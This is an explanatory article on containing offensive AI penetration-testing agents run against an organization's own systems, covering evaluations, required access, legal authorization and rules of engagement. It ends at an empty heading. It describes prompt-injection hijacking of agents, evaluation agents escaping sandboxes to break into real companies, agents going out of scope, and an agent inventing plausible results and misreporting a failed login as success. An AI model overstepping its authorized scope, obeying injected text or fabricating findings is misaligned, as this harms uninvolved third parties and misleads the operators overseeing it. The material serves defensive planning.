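# Containing offensive AI agents that an organization runs against its own systems

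## What is an offensive AI agent, and why contain one that works for you?

An offensive AI agent is an AI model with tools and the goal of finding and exploiting security weaknesses. Its operator is the organization or person that runs it and is responsible for it, and its target is the system the operator tells it to test. Organizations have begun to use such agents on their own networks and applications, hoping to find weaknesses before an attacker does. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) attributes this interest to a lasting shortage of skilled security staff and to computer systems that have grown beyond what people can check by hand.

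An agent that can break into a company's systems on the company's behalf can also break into them when nobody there meant it to, and it may well start from inside the network.

### Penetration tests and red teams

The practice is much older than AI agents. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says these tests often involve real attacks on real systems and data, with the tools that attackers commonly use. While a vulnerability scanner checks only whether a weakness might be present, a penetration tester exploits the weakness to prove it exists, then usually tries to combine it with others to get further than any one of them would allow.

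NIST divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any testing begins, testers and managers settle the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may attack, how and when they may attack it, and when they must stop. The scope is the set of systems and actions that those rules permit. Testers then move back and forth between discovery and attack, because each bit of access reveals more of the network to attack. A test may start outside the firewall, with little more than a range of addresses, or inside it, with the access of an ordinary employee or even an administrator.

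Penetration testing can damage systems or make them inoperable. NIST warns that experienced testers reduce this risk but never eliminate it. Because of the high cost and possible impact, NIST says that one penetration test a year may be enough. An agent can make tests much cheaper to repeat, but a single bad step still does as much damage.

A red team has a broader job. NIST's glossary entry *red team* defines it as a group authorized to imitate a likely adversary's attack on an organization. The exercise shows what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders (the blue team). Red teaming and penetration testing overlap, since a penetration test can also reveal whether anyone notices the attack. An offensive agent can be used for either.

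### A model in a loop

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. On its own, the model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and limits, and turns its text into actions. An agent, in the general sense, is the whole system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists the parts as the model, outside tools and data sources, memory and planning steps. People design and configure the system, which then runs without their continuous intervention.

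The harness first gives the model the goal, the rules and a description of each tool. The model then writes a request to use a tool, such as a scanner that lists which machines on a network respond. The harness runs the scanner and adds the output to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next request. This repeats until the model reports a finding, uses up its budget or somebody stops it. T Y and Nath call this an observe–plan–act loop. The tools usually include a web browser, collections of ready-made attack programs, and a shell, which is a command line that can do nearly anything the user's account permits. Some designs split the work among several agents, with one planning and others scanning, attacking or checking results.

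Earlier automation was more predictable. It worked out likely attack paths from fixed databases of known weaknesses and rules written by experts, and left the reasoning to a human analyst. A language model can interpret an error message that no rule covers and change course. This makes it useful for this work, but it also means the operator cannot list beforehand everything it will do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that the same instructions can lead to different actions on different runs. Some systems, such as the research system PentestGPT, have a person approve each command before it runs, but many others execute commands directly.

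### What the operator hands over

To do its work the agent needs things that an intruder would otherwise have to steal or build.

An offensive agent needs a position on the network. A firewall hides most of an organization's systems from the outside, so a scan reveals far less to an outside tester than to an inside one. An agent on an internal machine is already past the firewall, which stops most attackers.

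The agent often needs credentials too, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity to a system. A key is easier to steal if operators share it among several agents or never change it. A thief who uses the key acts under a trusted name, so the activity looks legitimate in the logs.

An offensive agent needs attack tools to do its work, so they are already installed on its machine, and the security staff expect to see them running. An intruder who takes over an ordinary office computer has to smuggle such tools in, which may set off an alarm.

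Memory may be the least obvious of these advantages. An agent on a long task keeps notes on what it has tried and what worked. After a few days, those notes become a list of the organization's weaknesses, each confirmed by a working attack and many not yet repaired. An intruder might need weeks to compile the same list.

The Directorate and its partners advise organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They had office work in mind, and their examples involve procurement, customer support and software updates. Running an offensive agent on a live network is hard to reconcile with that advice. An operator who does so is accepting a risk that six national agencies advise against, and has to reduce it through containment.

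### An insider that is not a person

Security staff already use the term "insider threat" for the harm that trusted parties can do. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. The threat is that this person will use the access or knowledge to harm the organization, whether through malice, carelessness or an honest mistake. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's National Insider Threat Center, treats risk as a matter of the likelihood and severity of harm. Insider risk, then, is the chance that someone or something with legitimate access harms the organization, on purpose or not.

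The words "or something" go beyond CISA's definition, and official guidance has not settled whether an AI agent can be an insider. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers outsiders who use AI to deceive employees, but not AI agents as insiders. Rex Booth, the security chief of SailPoint, argued in that article that the category should include them, though he has an interest in the answer because SailPoint sells software for managing identities. But four months earlier, CISA had co-signed the Directorate's guide, which warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat.

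The comparison fits an offensive agent well, up to a point. Like a human tester, the agent has legitimate access and soon knows more about the organization's weak points than most of the staff do. Misuse by either is hard to spot because their job is to attack systems. NIST notes that some wireless intrusion detection systems can ignore the alarms that a particular testing device sets off. They would ignore those alarms no matter who controlled the device.

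Agents differ from human testers in both speed and number. The Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A human tester who misreads the scope makes one mistake, but a badly written instruction in a harness reaches every copy of the agent that the operator starts. Some agents also start sub-agents, which the operator cannot always see.

A human tester who goes out of scope may lose their career or go to prison, but nobody can prosecute an agent. After OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's servers, the research group Epoch AI remarked in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the same act by a human would have been a serious crime. Any deterrence has to work on the people around the agent, which is a good reason to follow the Directorate's advice and write down in advance who is legally accountable.

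Human insiders also tend to give some warning. Theis lists signs such as heavy debt, quarrels with supervisors and an announced resignation, and reports that in the center's case files such behavior appeared before any technical trace. Programs that watch only for technical traces may therefore catch the harm too late to prevent it. An agent has no debts and does not resign, so its operator has only technical traces to watch. There are plenty of them, because a harness can record every command and many models write out their reasoning before they act.

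The last difference is the hardest to fix. Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. A human recruiter who found that line would know the candidate had written it. The model receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing to enforce a boundary between the two.

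David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, a weakness in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by making the database always treat that input as data. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C thinks it quite possible that they never will.

David C passes on the rule of thumb that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An email assistant can work under this rule, but an offensive agent hardly can, because it has to read whatever a possibly hostile machine sends back and then act on it with attack tools. T Y and Nath make the related complaint that developers built the usual language-model protections for chat, where a person supervises, the input is mostly trustworthy and the output is only words.

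### Overreach, hijacking and repurposing

Harm from an offensive agent can come about by three routes, which differ in who, if anybody, intends it.

In overreach, the agent leaves its scope while pursuing its task, with no outside attacker involved. Suppose a hospital sets an agent to test its appointment website, with the goal of reaching patient records. The agent finds a password that also opens a supplier's billing system, and logs in there because the supplier holds patient records too. The hospital has now attacked its supplier. The Directorate and its partners describe a milder version, in which an agent told to keep a system running switches off security updates because they require restarts. Penetration testing is especially prone to overreach because it works by using a little access to gain more. The agent needs an outside limit, either an instruction to stop or a control that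 forces it to.

In hijacking, an outsider takes control of the agent, often through content that the agent reads. For example, a retailer's agent might test an old web server that an intruder already controls without the retailer's knowledge. The intruder has left text there for any AI model to read. The agent treats the text as part of its orders and sends the intruder the credentials it has collected so far.

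Repurposing means using the agent, its tools or its findings for something other than the authorized test. It doesn't require tricking the agent. For example, a bank engineer who is authorized to start the agent could run it against the payroll system to see what colleagues earn. The engineer could also sell a report of weaknesses that the bank hasn't repaired. In one of the Directorate's scenarios, a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

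A case can combine routes. Someone who steals the agent's key and runs the agent from outside is partly hijacking it and partly repurposing it. The distinction is still useful because a control that works on one route may do nothing on another. For example, egress control is a network-enforced limit on which outside addresses a system can reach. It would have kept the hospital's agent out of the supplier's system and prevented the intruder from getting the retailer's credentials, but it would not have stopped the engineer at the bank, whose target was internal.

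### Real systems and simulated ones

Much of the public evidence about offensive agents comes from cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack, usually on simulated targets. Before releasing a model, AI companies run them to learn what it can do and which protections it needs. An evaluation produces a score rather than the list of weaknesses to repair that an operator gets from testing its own systems.

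A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model receives a fictional scenario and is told that a secret, the flag, is on another machine in the network. It has to break in and get the secret by any method it can find. The model normally works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine what runs inside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests and limit their effect on the outside world. Evaluators often switch off the cyber safeguards, the filters that block dangerous security work in released models, because leaving them on would make the score understate what the model can do, according to OpenAI's technical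 report on the same incident.

In an evaluation, nothing inside the sandbox is worth protecting, so safety depends entirely on keeping the agent inside it. On a real network, however, the agent can do damage with its first command, even if it stays within its scope.

Containment failed in 2026, when models under evaluation at OpenAI and at Anthropic reached the internet and broke into the systems of real companies. Anthropic concluded that a fictional test range can look low-risk even when a capable agent inside it is a substantial threat by itself. These failures matter to operators because their own agents have the same parts: a model, a harness, attack tools, a goal that requires breaking in, and a boundary that somebody configured and trusted. Test scores also carry over to real attacks. Epoch AI argued that expert assessments and cyber benchmark results had already led it to expect models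 capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The rate of failures in these evaluations carries over much less well to an operator's own network. Some evaluation tasks may have no known solution, which gives an agent a reason to look for one elsewhere. Anthropic's models were also told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which an operator would not tell an agent on a live network. They ran without the filters on Anthropic's generally available models, which Anthropic believes would have blocked what happened. But the incidents included breaking in through weak passwords, which is ordinary work for a penetration tester. An operator who wants this done under authorization presumably also needs a model whose filters allow it.

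## What do these agents find, and how much access do they need?

Offensive agents find real weaknesses on live networks, though they also report some that do not exist. The best public evidence comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten professional testers and a group of AI agents had the same job on a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. All ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system, even though the university checked the network for weaknesses every month and enforced strict patching.

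### Agents against professionals

Each professional received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions, and a virtual machine with attack tools, and could work for up to ten hours. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine. Most agents were existing products or research systems, but the team also built its own harness, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at once in this test, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

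Lin and colleagues scored each finding on how hard it was to detect and exploit, and added up to eight points for its severity.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
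| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The ranking depends partly on the scoring, which rewards difficult exploits more than an ordinary penetration test would. This version had nine valid findings, which places it third by count, behind two people with 13 each. The team acknowledges that the sample was too small for statistical tests.

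The version of ARTEMIS that beat nine of ten human testers cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, but it beat only five of the ten, and nearly half of its findings were wrong. The $59 and $18 cover only the use of the models, not the people who watched them. People often misquote the cost. For example, AppSec Santa, a website that reviews security tools, gives $18 an hour as the cost of beating nine of the ten testers.

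The agents' mistakes came largely from working through a command line. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen at once. It also missed a critical weakness that eight of the ten professionals found, because exploiting it required a graphical interface. But the command line also let ARTEMIS break into an old server that no human tester could, because modern browsers would not load the server's page.

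Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once. The agent seems to have had the skill to exploit these weaknesses but no reason to look in the right place, which is one argument for giving agents more information.

Two of the other systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and the research system MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without any refusals. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness and its instructions, so an operator should not rely on the model's refusals to limit an agent.

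Despite the low price, the team took several precautions. A researcher watched every agent session and could stop it by killing the process, shutting down the machine or cutting its network connection. Someone in the university's IT department monitored the network at the same time. The rules excluded outside suppliers and cloud companies from the scope and banned anything likely to cause an outage, destroy data or lock people out of their accounts.

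Lin and colleagues report that no agent went out of scope or did anything unsafe, but the main comparison included only eight agent runs, three of which found nothing. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions that the network's defenses would normally have blocked. The result supports running a closely watched agent for a day or so, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent can safely run unattended for a year.

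### Many servers, and many stages

A laboratory test can vary the target more than a test on a single live network can. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 300 servers for *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*. Each ran one service with a publicly known flaw and either one or three services with no known flaw. The agent received the server's address, a few standard tools and about 40 minutes. It passed if it gained a working command line on the server in any of three attempts.

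The 19 models tested succeeded on between 10.7% and 69.3% of the servers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, followed closely by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The extra services made little difference. Success correlated strongly with a model's score on a general benchmark (0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others), so an operator's agents will probably become better attackers whenever it switches to a better model. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, and Dhakal (2026) found in *Baselines Before Architecture* that newer models substantially improve results even with the same harness.

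These numbers do not apply directly to an operator's own systems. Each of the 300 servers had a flaw that researchers had already published. The test also ended once the agent got into one machine, and no defenders were trying to remove it.

Some of the agents' success came from their tools. Gemini exploited a flaw that became public after the model's training data ended, because the attack toolkit contained a working module for it. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when it had their descriptions, and 7% when it did not. Luo and colleagues supplied no descriptions, and their best models did far better than 7%. Newer models explain part of the difference, but the toolkit's ready-made attacks probably made up for some of the missing descriptions, which complicates the comparison.

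Many attacks continue after the first machine is breached, and agents still do poorly at the later stages. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes how five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies. They found that agents can often handle a single stage of an attack but lose track of credentials, open sessions and routes through the network when they move to the next. In one benchmark in the review, the success rate over the whole sequence was 31%. Agents work from outdated information or record a password under the wrong machine. They also accept output that looks right as proof that an action worked, as ARTEMIS did with the login page.

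Incalmo, a research system in the review, reached its goal in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best alternative did so in three. But on the university network, Incalmo stalled while still surveying the network and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task plan. A fixed plan may suit simulated networks better than a real one, which has odd and forgotten machines.

Poor bookkeeping is also a containment problem. An agent that files a password under the wrong machine may try it there, which could lock an employee's account or let the agent into a system outside its scope. The reviewers therefore want a record of where each credential an agent finds came from, who owns it, which target the agent may try it on and when it expires. Changes left in place after a test can create new weaknesses, so the reviewers also want agents to restore every file, permission and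 scheduled task they change, and testers to measure whether they did.

### What operators can buy

Organizations can buy these agents instead of building them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made penetration testing by its AWS Security Agent generally available in March 2026. It charges $50 per hour the agent works and estimates that testing a typical application costs $1,200. AWS says that some customers saved 70–90% compared with manual tests, and that the agent tries to exploit each weakness before reporting it, to reduce false positives.

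AWS also claims a 92.5% success rate on CVE Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications. Luo and colleagues criticize that benchmark for giving agents too much information, including the attack's objective and sometimes how to carry it out. AWS used version 2.0, which may differ from the version they examined, but the figure is still probably weak evidence of how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar application.

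In November 2026, Picus Security launched a product meant for production, the live systems that staff and customers depend on. Lagonsin (2026) describes it from the company's account in *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls*. The customer approves the scope and techniques beforehand and picks one of three operating levels, from Cautious to Elevated. Picus says that fixed rules block destructive actions whatever the agent discovers, and that a kill switch stops the run. Customers can let the agent choose its own methods, in a mode still in early access. For more predictable runs, Picus also lets them restrict the agent to a library of attacks that the company has already tested.

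Neither AWS's launch post nor Lagonsin's article reports a false-positive rate or how often tests have disrupted customers' systems, both of which a buyer would want to know.

### What each step of access adds

An operator can give an agent access to source code alone, a replica of the system, the production system without credentials, or the production system with credentials. At each level, the agent can find weaknesses it could not find at the previous one, and it can also cause a new kind of harm.

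An agent given only source code can find a good deal without touching any running system. In one of AWS's examples, an administrators' page returns the password to the customer database. An ordinary code scanner does not flag the page because the code does what its developers intended. Their planning documents show that they expected a login gateway to keep outsiders away. An agent that reads both the code and the documents can question that assumption, but it cannot show that the gateway fails.

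The danger of an agent confined to source code is a leak, since source code often contains forgotten passwords. Such an agent cannot crash a service or delete a customer's records.

An agent can prove its findings on a replica of the system, because the operator can restore any data it destroys there. It can also try attacks that would be too risky on a live system. *Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) points out that commercial testing platforms avoid flaws in how programs handle memory, because exploiting one can crash the program. The paper proposes trying such attacks on a copy of the target.

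But Astra's *Should I run a vulnerability scan on Production or Staging environment?*, a help page from a company that sells security tests, warns that a test on a replica can miss weaknesses where the replica's configuration or features differ from the original's, and can report false ones where its security is looser. A replica may also hold real customer records, or passwords that work elsewhere. Its isolation can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

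Testing production systems without credentials shows what an outsider can reach, including machines that nobody remembered to copy. A replica would probably leave out a server like the old one that only ARTEMIS got into. Agents can find many flaws with this much access. According to AppSec Santa, an agent from the company XBOW reached first place in June 2025 on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people who report flaws in their systems, and XBOW later published more than 1,060 valid reports.

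At this step the agent can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Lin and colleagues note that even a large network scan, usually the first thing a tester does, can slow or stop important services. Attacks on a database can erase or alter records. An agent that goes beyond its permitted targets can also harm a connected supplier or cloud company.

With production credentials, an agent can also test the parts of an application behind the login, where AWS says most weaknesses lie. AWS advises customers to supply accounts for several roles. Given an ordinary account and an administrator's account, the agent can check whether the ordinary account can do things reserved for administrators. But the agent, or anyone who hijacks it, can also do whatever those accounts allow, such as reading customer records or changing orders.

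Operators can give an agent more access than they realize when they set up a test. AWS's setup guide, *Enable penetration test*, recommends a default set of permissions unless the customer has specific security requirements. The set covers private networks, logs and Secrets Manager, where AWS customers store passwords and keys. A test of one web shop may need only a small part of that. The ARTEMIS study suggests starting with less access, since a student's account was enough for both professionals and agents to find critical weaknesses.

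### Continuous testing, replicas and people

In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI advised organizations to run their own red-team agents continuously and autonomously against their production systems. These agents would try to break what OpenAI calls security invariants, which are properties that should always hold, such as a rule that a certain group of machines can never reach the internet. OpenAI argues that these systems change constantly and that several harmless-looking changes can together open a gap, which an attacker's agents may find quickly. An annual test could leave such a gap open for months.

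OpenAI sells the models that such agents run on, so it has an interest in the advice. It was also still working toward the practice itself. It described initial assessments of its own research systems through its existing red-team processes, and said it was working to make those assessments more autonomous and continuous. But the worry about attackers has support outside OpenAI. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) finds that a capable attack agent already needs only a freely downloadable model and ordinary graphics chips, so attackers can use such agents whether or not an organization tests itself with them.

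Companies that sell these tests are among those who recommend running them on replicas. In its security guidance, AWS tells customers to aim its agent at non-production systems that mirror the real ones, because the agent's tools may change data or settings. In *Preparing Your Test Environment*, the penetration testing firm Software Secured says it always tests networks in production but strongly recommends testing applications on a copy, which seems a sensible distinction because application tests can cause outages or delete data. If a customer must test an application in production, the firm recommends backups before the test and at regular intervals during it.

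Others accept the agents but want people in charge of the results. Astra would use agents for broad, continuous coverage and leave validation, judgment and regulatory sign-off to human experts. Astra has a commercial interest here as well, but the false positives in the ARTEMIS study support its case for human validation. A skilled person has to work out which six of the GPT-5 version's 11 findings were real, and the $18 an hour doesn't cover that person's time.

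OpenAI's advice is easier to defend for a narrow check than for an open-ended search. An agent testing whether a group of machines can reach the internet must run on one of them, but it may not need any passwords. An agent told to find anything wrong anywhere needs far more access, so it is safer to start it on a replica.

Running an agent continuously also makes it harder to maintain the safeguard used in the university test, where a person watched every session and could end it. A week has 168 hours, so watching one agent around the clock would take at least four full-time employees.

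## What must the rules of engagement say when the tester is an AI agent?

Rules of engagement for an AI agent must spell out much that a human tester would take for granted. As far as possible, they must use terms that software can check, because nobody may be watching when the agent reaches a limit. NIST wrote its 2008 testing guide for human testers, but the guide's template for rules of engagement covers most of what an operator has to decide.

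### What ordinary rules cover

Rules of engagement authorize testing as well as limit it. Breaking into a server usually violates an organization's own policies, but the signed rules make an exception for the testers. Under NIST's definition, testers can carry out the listed activities without asking for further permission.

The template begins with spaces for the name of every tester, the tools they may use and the hours they may work, which for a busy site might be in the evening. The organization should also know the network addresses of the testers' machines, so that its administrators can tell the test from a real attack.

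The rules then list the targets by network address. NIST wants a separate list of systems that the testers must leave alone, and its example is a payroll database too important to risk. This second list protects those systems if the target list includes them by mistake, for example because an address range is slightly too wide.

The rules then set out which techniques the testers may use. If testers intend to crack passwords, for example, the plan should explain how they will obtain the passwords. NIST wants prohibitions, such as a ban on creating or changing files, to leave "no room for interpretation". Other clauses cover how testers store, send and destroy the data they collect.

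The rules also need contacts and stop conditions, so that both sides know what counts as an incident, when testing has to halt and who can allow it to resume. NIST recommends that testers who find a real intruder report it immediately and stop testing the systems involved. The head of the test team and a senior manager sign the document, and any departure from it needs their permission, normally in writing.

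An agent can work with a list of addresses or a timetable as easily as a person can, but other clauses need to be adapted. The operator should record the model version, harness version and list of tools instead of a tester's name, since a change to any of them produces a different tester. NIST also advises testers to reread the rules during the test, and a harness can similarly repeat them to the model at intervals.

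NIST expects testers to discuss questions about scope with the organization's contact. This instruction is much harder to carry over to an AI agent, because it only works if the tester notices that there is a question.

### Who can authorize an attack

Permission makes a penetration test legal. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The basic offence doesn't require any damage. The Act defines access as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anyone who is.

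The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorization when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to look up. An exclusion list can therefore matter legally even when it excludes only some files or databases on a computer the tester is allowed to access.

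Consent has to come from whoever has authority over the system being tested. A firm that rents a login service can manage its employees' accounts there, but only the supplier can authorize attacks on the servers, which probably serve other customers too. This is why NIST says that the owner of an outside network usually has to consent in writing, and treats systems shared between organizations similarly. A contract between the firm and its testers can settle who pays for damage to the supplier, but it can't replace the supplier's consent.

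XBOW's *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing* warns that an agent that moves from an approved application into a connected system may raise concerns under both laws before it does any visible harm. XBOW has a product to promote, but the warning fits the wording of the British Act. It is less clear how a knowledge requirement applies to an operator who did not know where the agent had gone, which affects who is responsible for any harm.

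The British government plans to relax the Computer Misuse Act for security researchers. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported a minister's promise of a legal defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards. In May 2026 the government included the reform in its National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*. But The Record quoted Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, as calling the proposal "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. An operator would be unwise to rely on it as a defence if an agent accesses a supplier's servers without authorization.

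### The Iowa courthouse

Even a signed agreement may not protect testers if the people involved understand it differently. In September 2019, two employees of the security firm Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, after midnight and set off the alarm. Iowa's state court administration had hired Coalfire to test the security of its buildings as well as its computers, and the agreement permitted lock-picking. The two men waited for the police and showed them a letter of authorization. Deputies phoned the state officials named in it and seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff arrived and had the men arrested, because the county owned the courthouse and he believed the state had no power to authorize a break-in there.

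The court administration later said it had not intended the work to include forced entry into a building. The testers spent the night in jail on charges of burglary and possession of burglary tools. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. Six years later, the county agreed to pay the two testers $600,000 to settle their lawsuit.

The client and the testers understood the same agreement differently. Clearer wording might have fixed that, but the testers would still have lacked the county's consent. An agent that follows a link from its client's application to a supplier's server is in much the same position, because the supplier may not have agreed to the test. Unlike the testers in the courthouse, the agent cannot stay and show someone a letter of authorization. NIST's template includes a form for testers to show the police. For an agent, the closest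 substitute is probably to give suppliers the IP addresses it works from and a phone number that somebody answers at any hour.

### Tests on live banking systems

The European Union requires banks and other financial institutions selected by regulators to undergo attacks on their live systems at least every three years. The requirement is in Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). In these threat-led penetration tests, testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the institution. The test covers critical functions such as payments. The institution proposes the scope, and a public authority validates it. The institution remains fully responsible for the test's effects and must arrange for suppliers within the scope to take part.

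The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework for such tests from the European Central Bank (ECB). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) makes much of it binding. A small control team inside the bank manages the test without telling the bank's defenders about it. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Testers report every week to the control team and to test managers from the public authority, and both must approve any change to the target systems.

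Under the regulation, testers may not:

- destroy equipment without authorization
- change data or systems in an uncontrolled way
- deliberately interrupt critical functions
- add systems outside the scope without authorization
- disclose the results without authorization

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) adds blackmail, threats and bribery to the activities that contracts should forbid. It also tells banks to confirm before the test that they can restore the systems in scope from backups, and it lets the control team halt the test at any time if it has caused damage or might do so.

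Afterwards, testers must remove their malware and securely delete the passwords they collected. The same list of duties includes "scope and date kill switches", which the regulation does not define. Presumably these stop an attack tool from working outside the agreed targets or after the agreed date. An operator could use both switches with an agent, and neither relies on the model's judgement.

Most of the other safeguards depend on qualified people. The European Commission requires an external team to have references, insurance, a manager with at least five years' experience, and at least two more testers with two years each. Under these rules, an agent could be one of the team's tools but could hardly replace the team.

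Improvisation is also riskier for an agent than for human testers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) says testers should be able to improvise, even with techniques that the plan does not mention. This seems reasonable for experienced people who talk to the control team often, ideally every day, but an agent might try hundreds of things between two daily meetings. It should instead report when certain events happen, such as when it gains access to a new machine. The ECB's guidance already has a version of this, since testers may need to contact the control team before they go further towards one of their goals.

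### What a human tester fills in

Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, ran an experiment at home that showed how much a simple objective leaves out. In an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, Buchanan describes setting up a private copy of Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used for training. Buchanan asked an AI agent to understand the application's attack surface, the places where an attacker might get in. The agent had a few basic tools, such as a port scanner, but at first no limits on where it could use them.

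The agent went out to the internet and examined the public copy of Juice Shop. It had followed its instructions, which fit the public copy as well as the private one. It also made up plausible results when it could not complete some steps.

Buchanan fixed both problems simply, by restricting the agent to the lab's own network addresses and making it return the raw output of its tools alongside its conclusions. The article is one person's account of a small experiment, and it gives no count of how often either failure happened. But some of the cyber evaluations that went wrong in 2026 also used prompts that stated no scope.

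A human tester would have known which copy Buchanan meant. Professionals make many such assumptions without writing them down. They stop and ask when another company's name appears on a login page. They don't treat a password they find as permission to use it everywhere. To prove that a customer database is open, they look at only a record or two. They put off a risky attack when they hear that the accounts department is closing the year's books.

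A capable model may make many of these assumptions too. The agents in the university network test stayed in scope, though they had written rules and a person watching every session. But an operator can't know in advance which assumption an agent will miss. XBOW cites an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance study in which 53% of organizations reported that their AI agents exceeded intended permissions at least occasionally. That figure covers all kinds of AI agents, so the rate for offensive agents could be higher or lower.

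Written rules help but may not be enough. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a 2026 student project by Ho at Stanford, gave four models the same objective and rules of engagement in two simulated settings. One was a business website with a database of personal information. The other was the control system of a water-treatment plant, where a careless command could change a pump or a chemical level. Each agent had 30 minutes per setting.

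Ho compared the agents' reports with a list of the weaknesses in each system. Every 20 seconds, a separate program checked that the system still worked for an ordinary user and, at the plant, that the chemicals were at safe levels. Ho also counted specific harms, such as viewing personal records and making unsafe changes to the plant.

| Model | Website: weaknesses found (of 11) | Website: checks passed | Website: personal records viewed | Plant: weaknesses found (of 10) | Plant: checks passed |
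|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 65% | 4,659 | 8 | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 | 100% | 21,619 | 2 | 100% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The agents that found the most also did the most harm. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini kept the website running perfectly but viewed thousands of personal records, although that count includes repeat views of the same record. Claude Haiku found eight of the ten weaknesses at the plant, but the plant failed most of its checks during the test. Gemini and Qwen did no recorded harm but found almost nothing, so their results are weak evidence about whether an agent can be both useful and careful.

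Ho measured harm but not whether the agents broke each written rule, so we can't tell from the results which rules failed. The prompt also required proof of each weakness, with evidence from the output, which may have encouraged the agents to open records. The combined risk score is also hard to interpret. It equals 1/(1 + L), where L is the weighted sum of the harms, so a run with no harm should score 1. But runs with no recorded harm scored 0.69, which implies an L of 0.45 that the published results don't explain.

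Ho ran each model only once in each setting, for eight runs in total, and used small, affordable models. Without repeats, it is impossible to distinguish a model's usual behavior from chance. Ho therefore declines to rank the models, and recommends using more scenarios and checking the scores against expert reviewers.

### A payroll application

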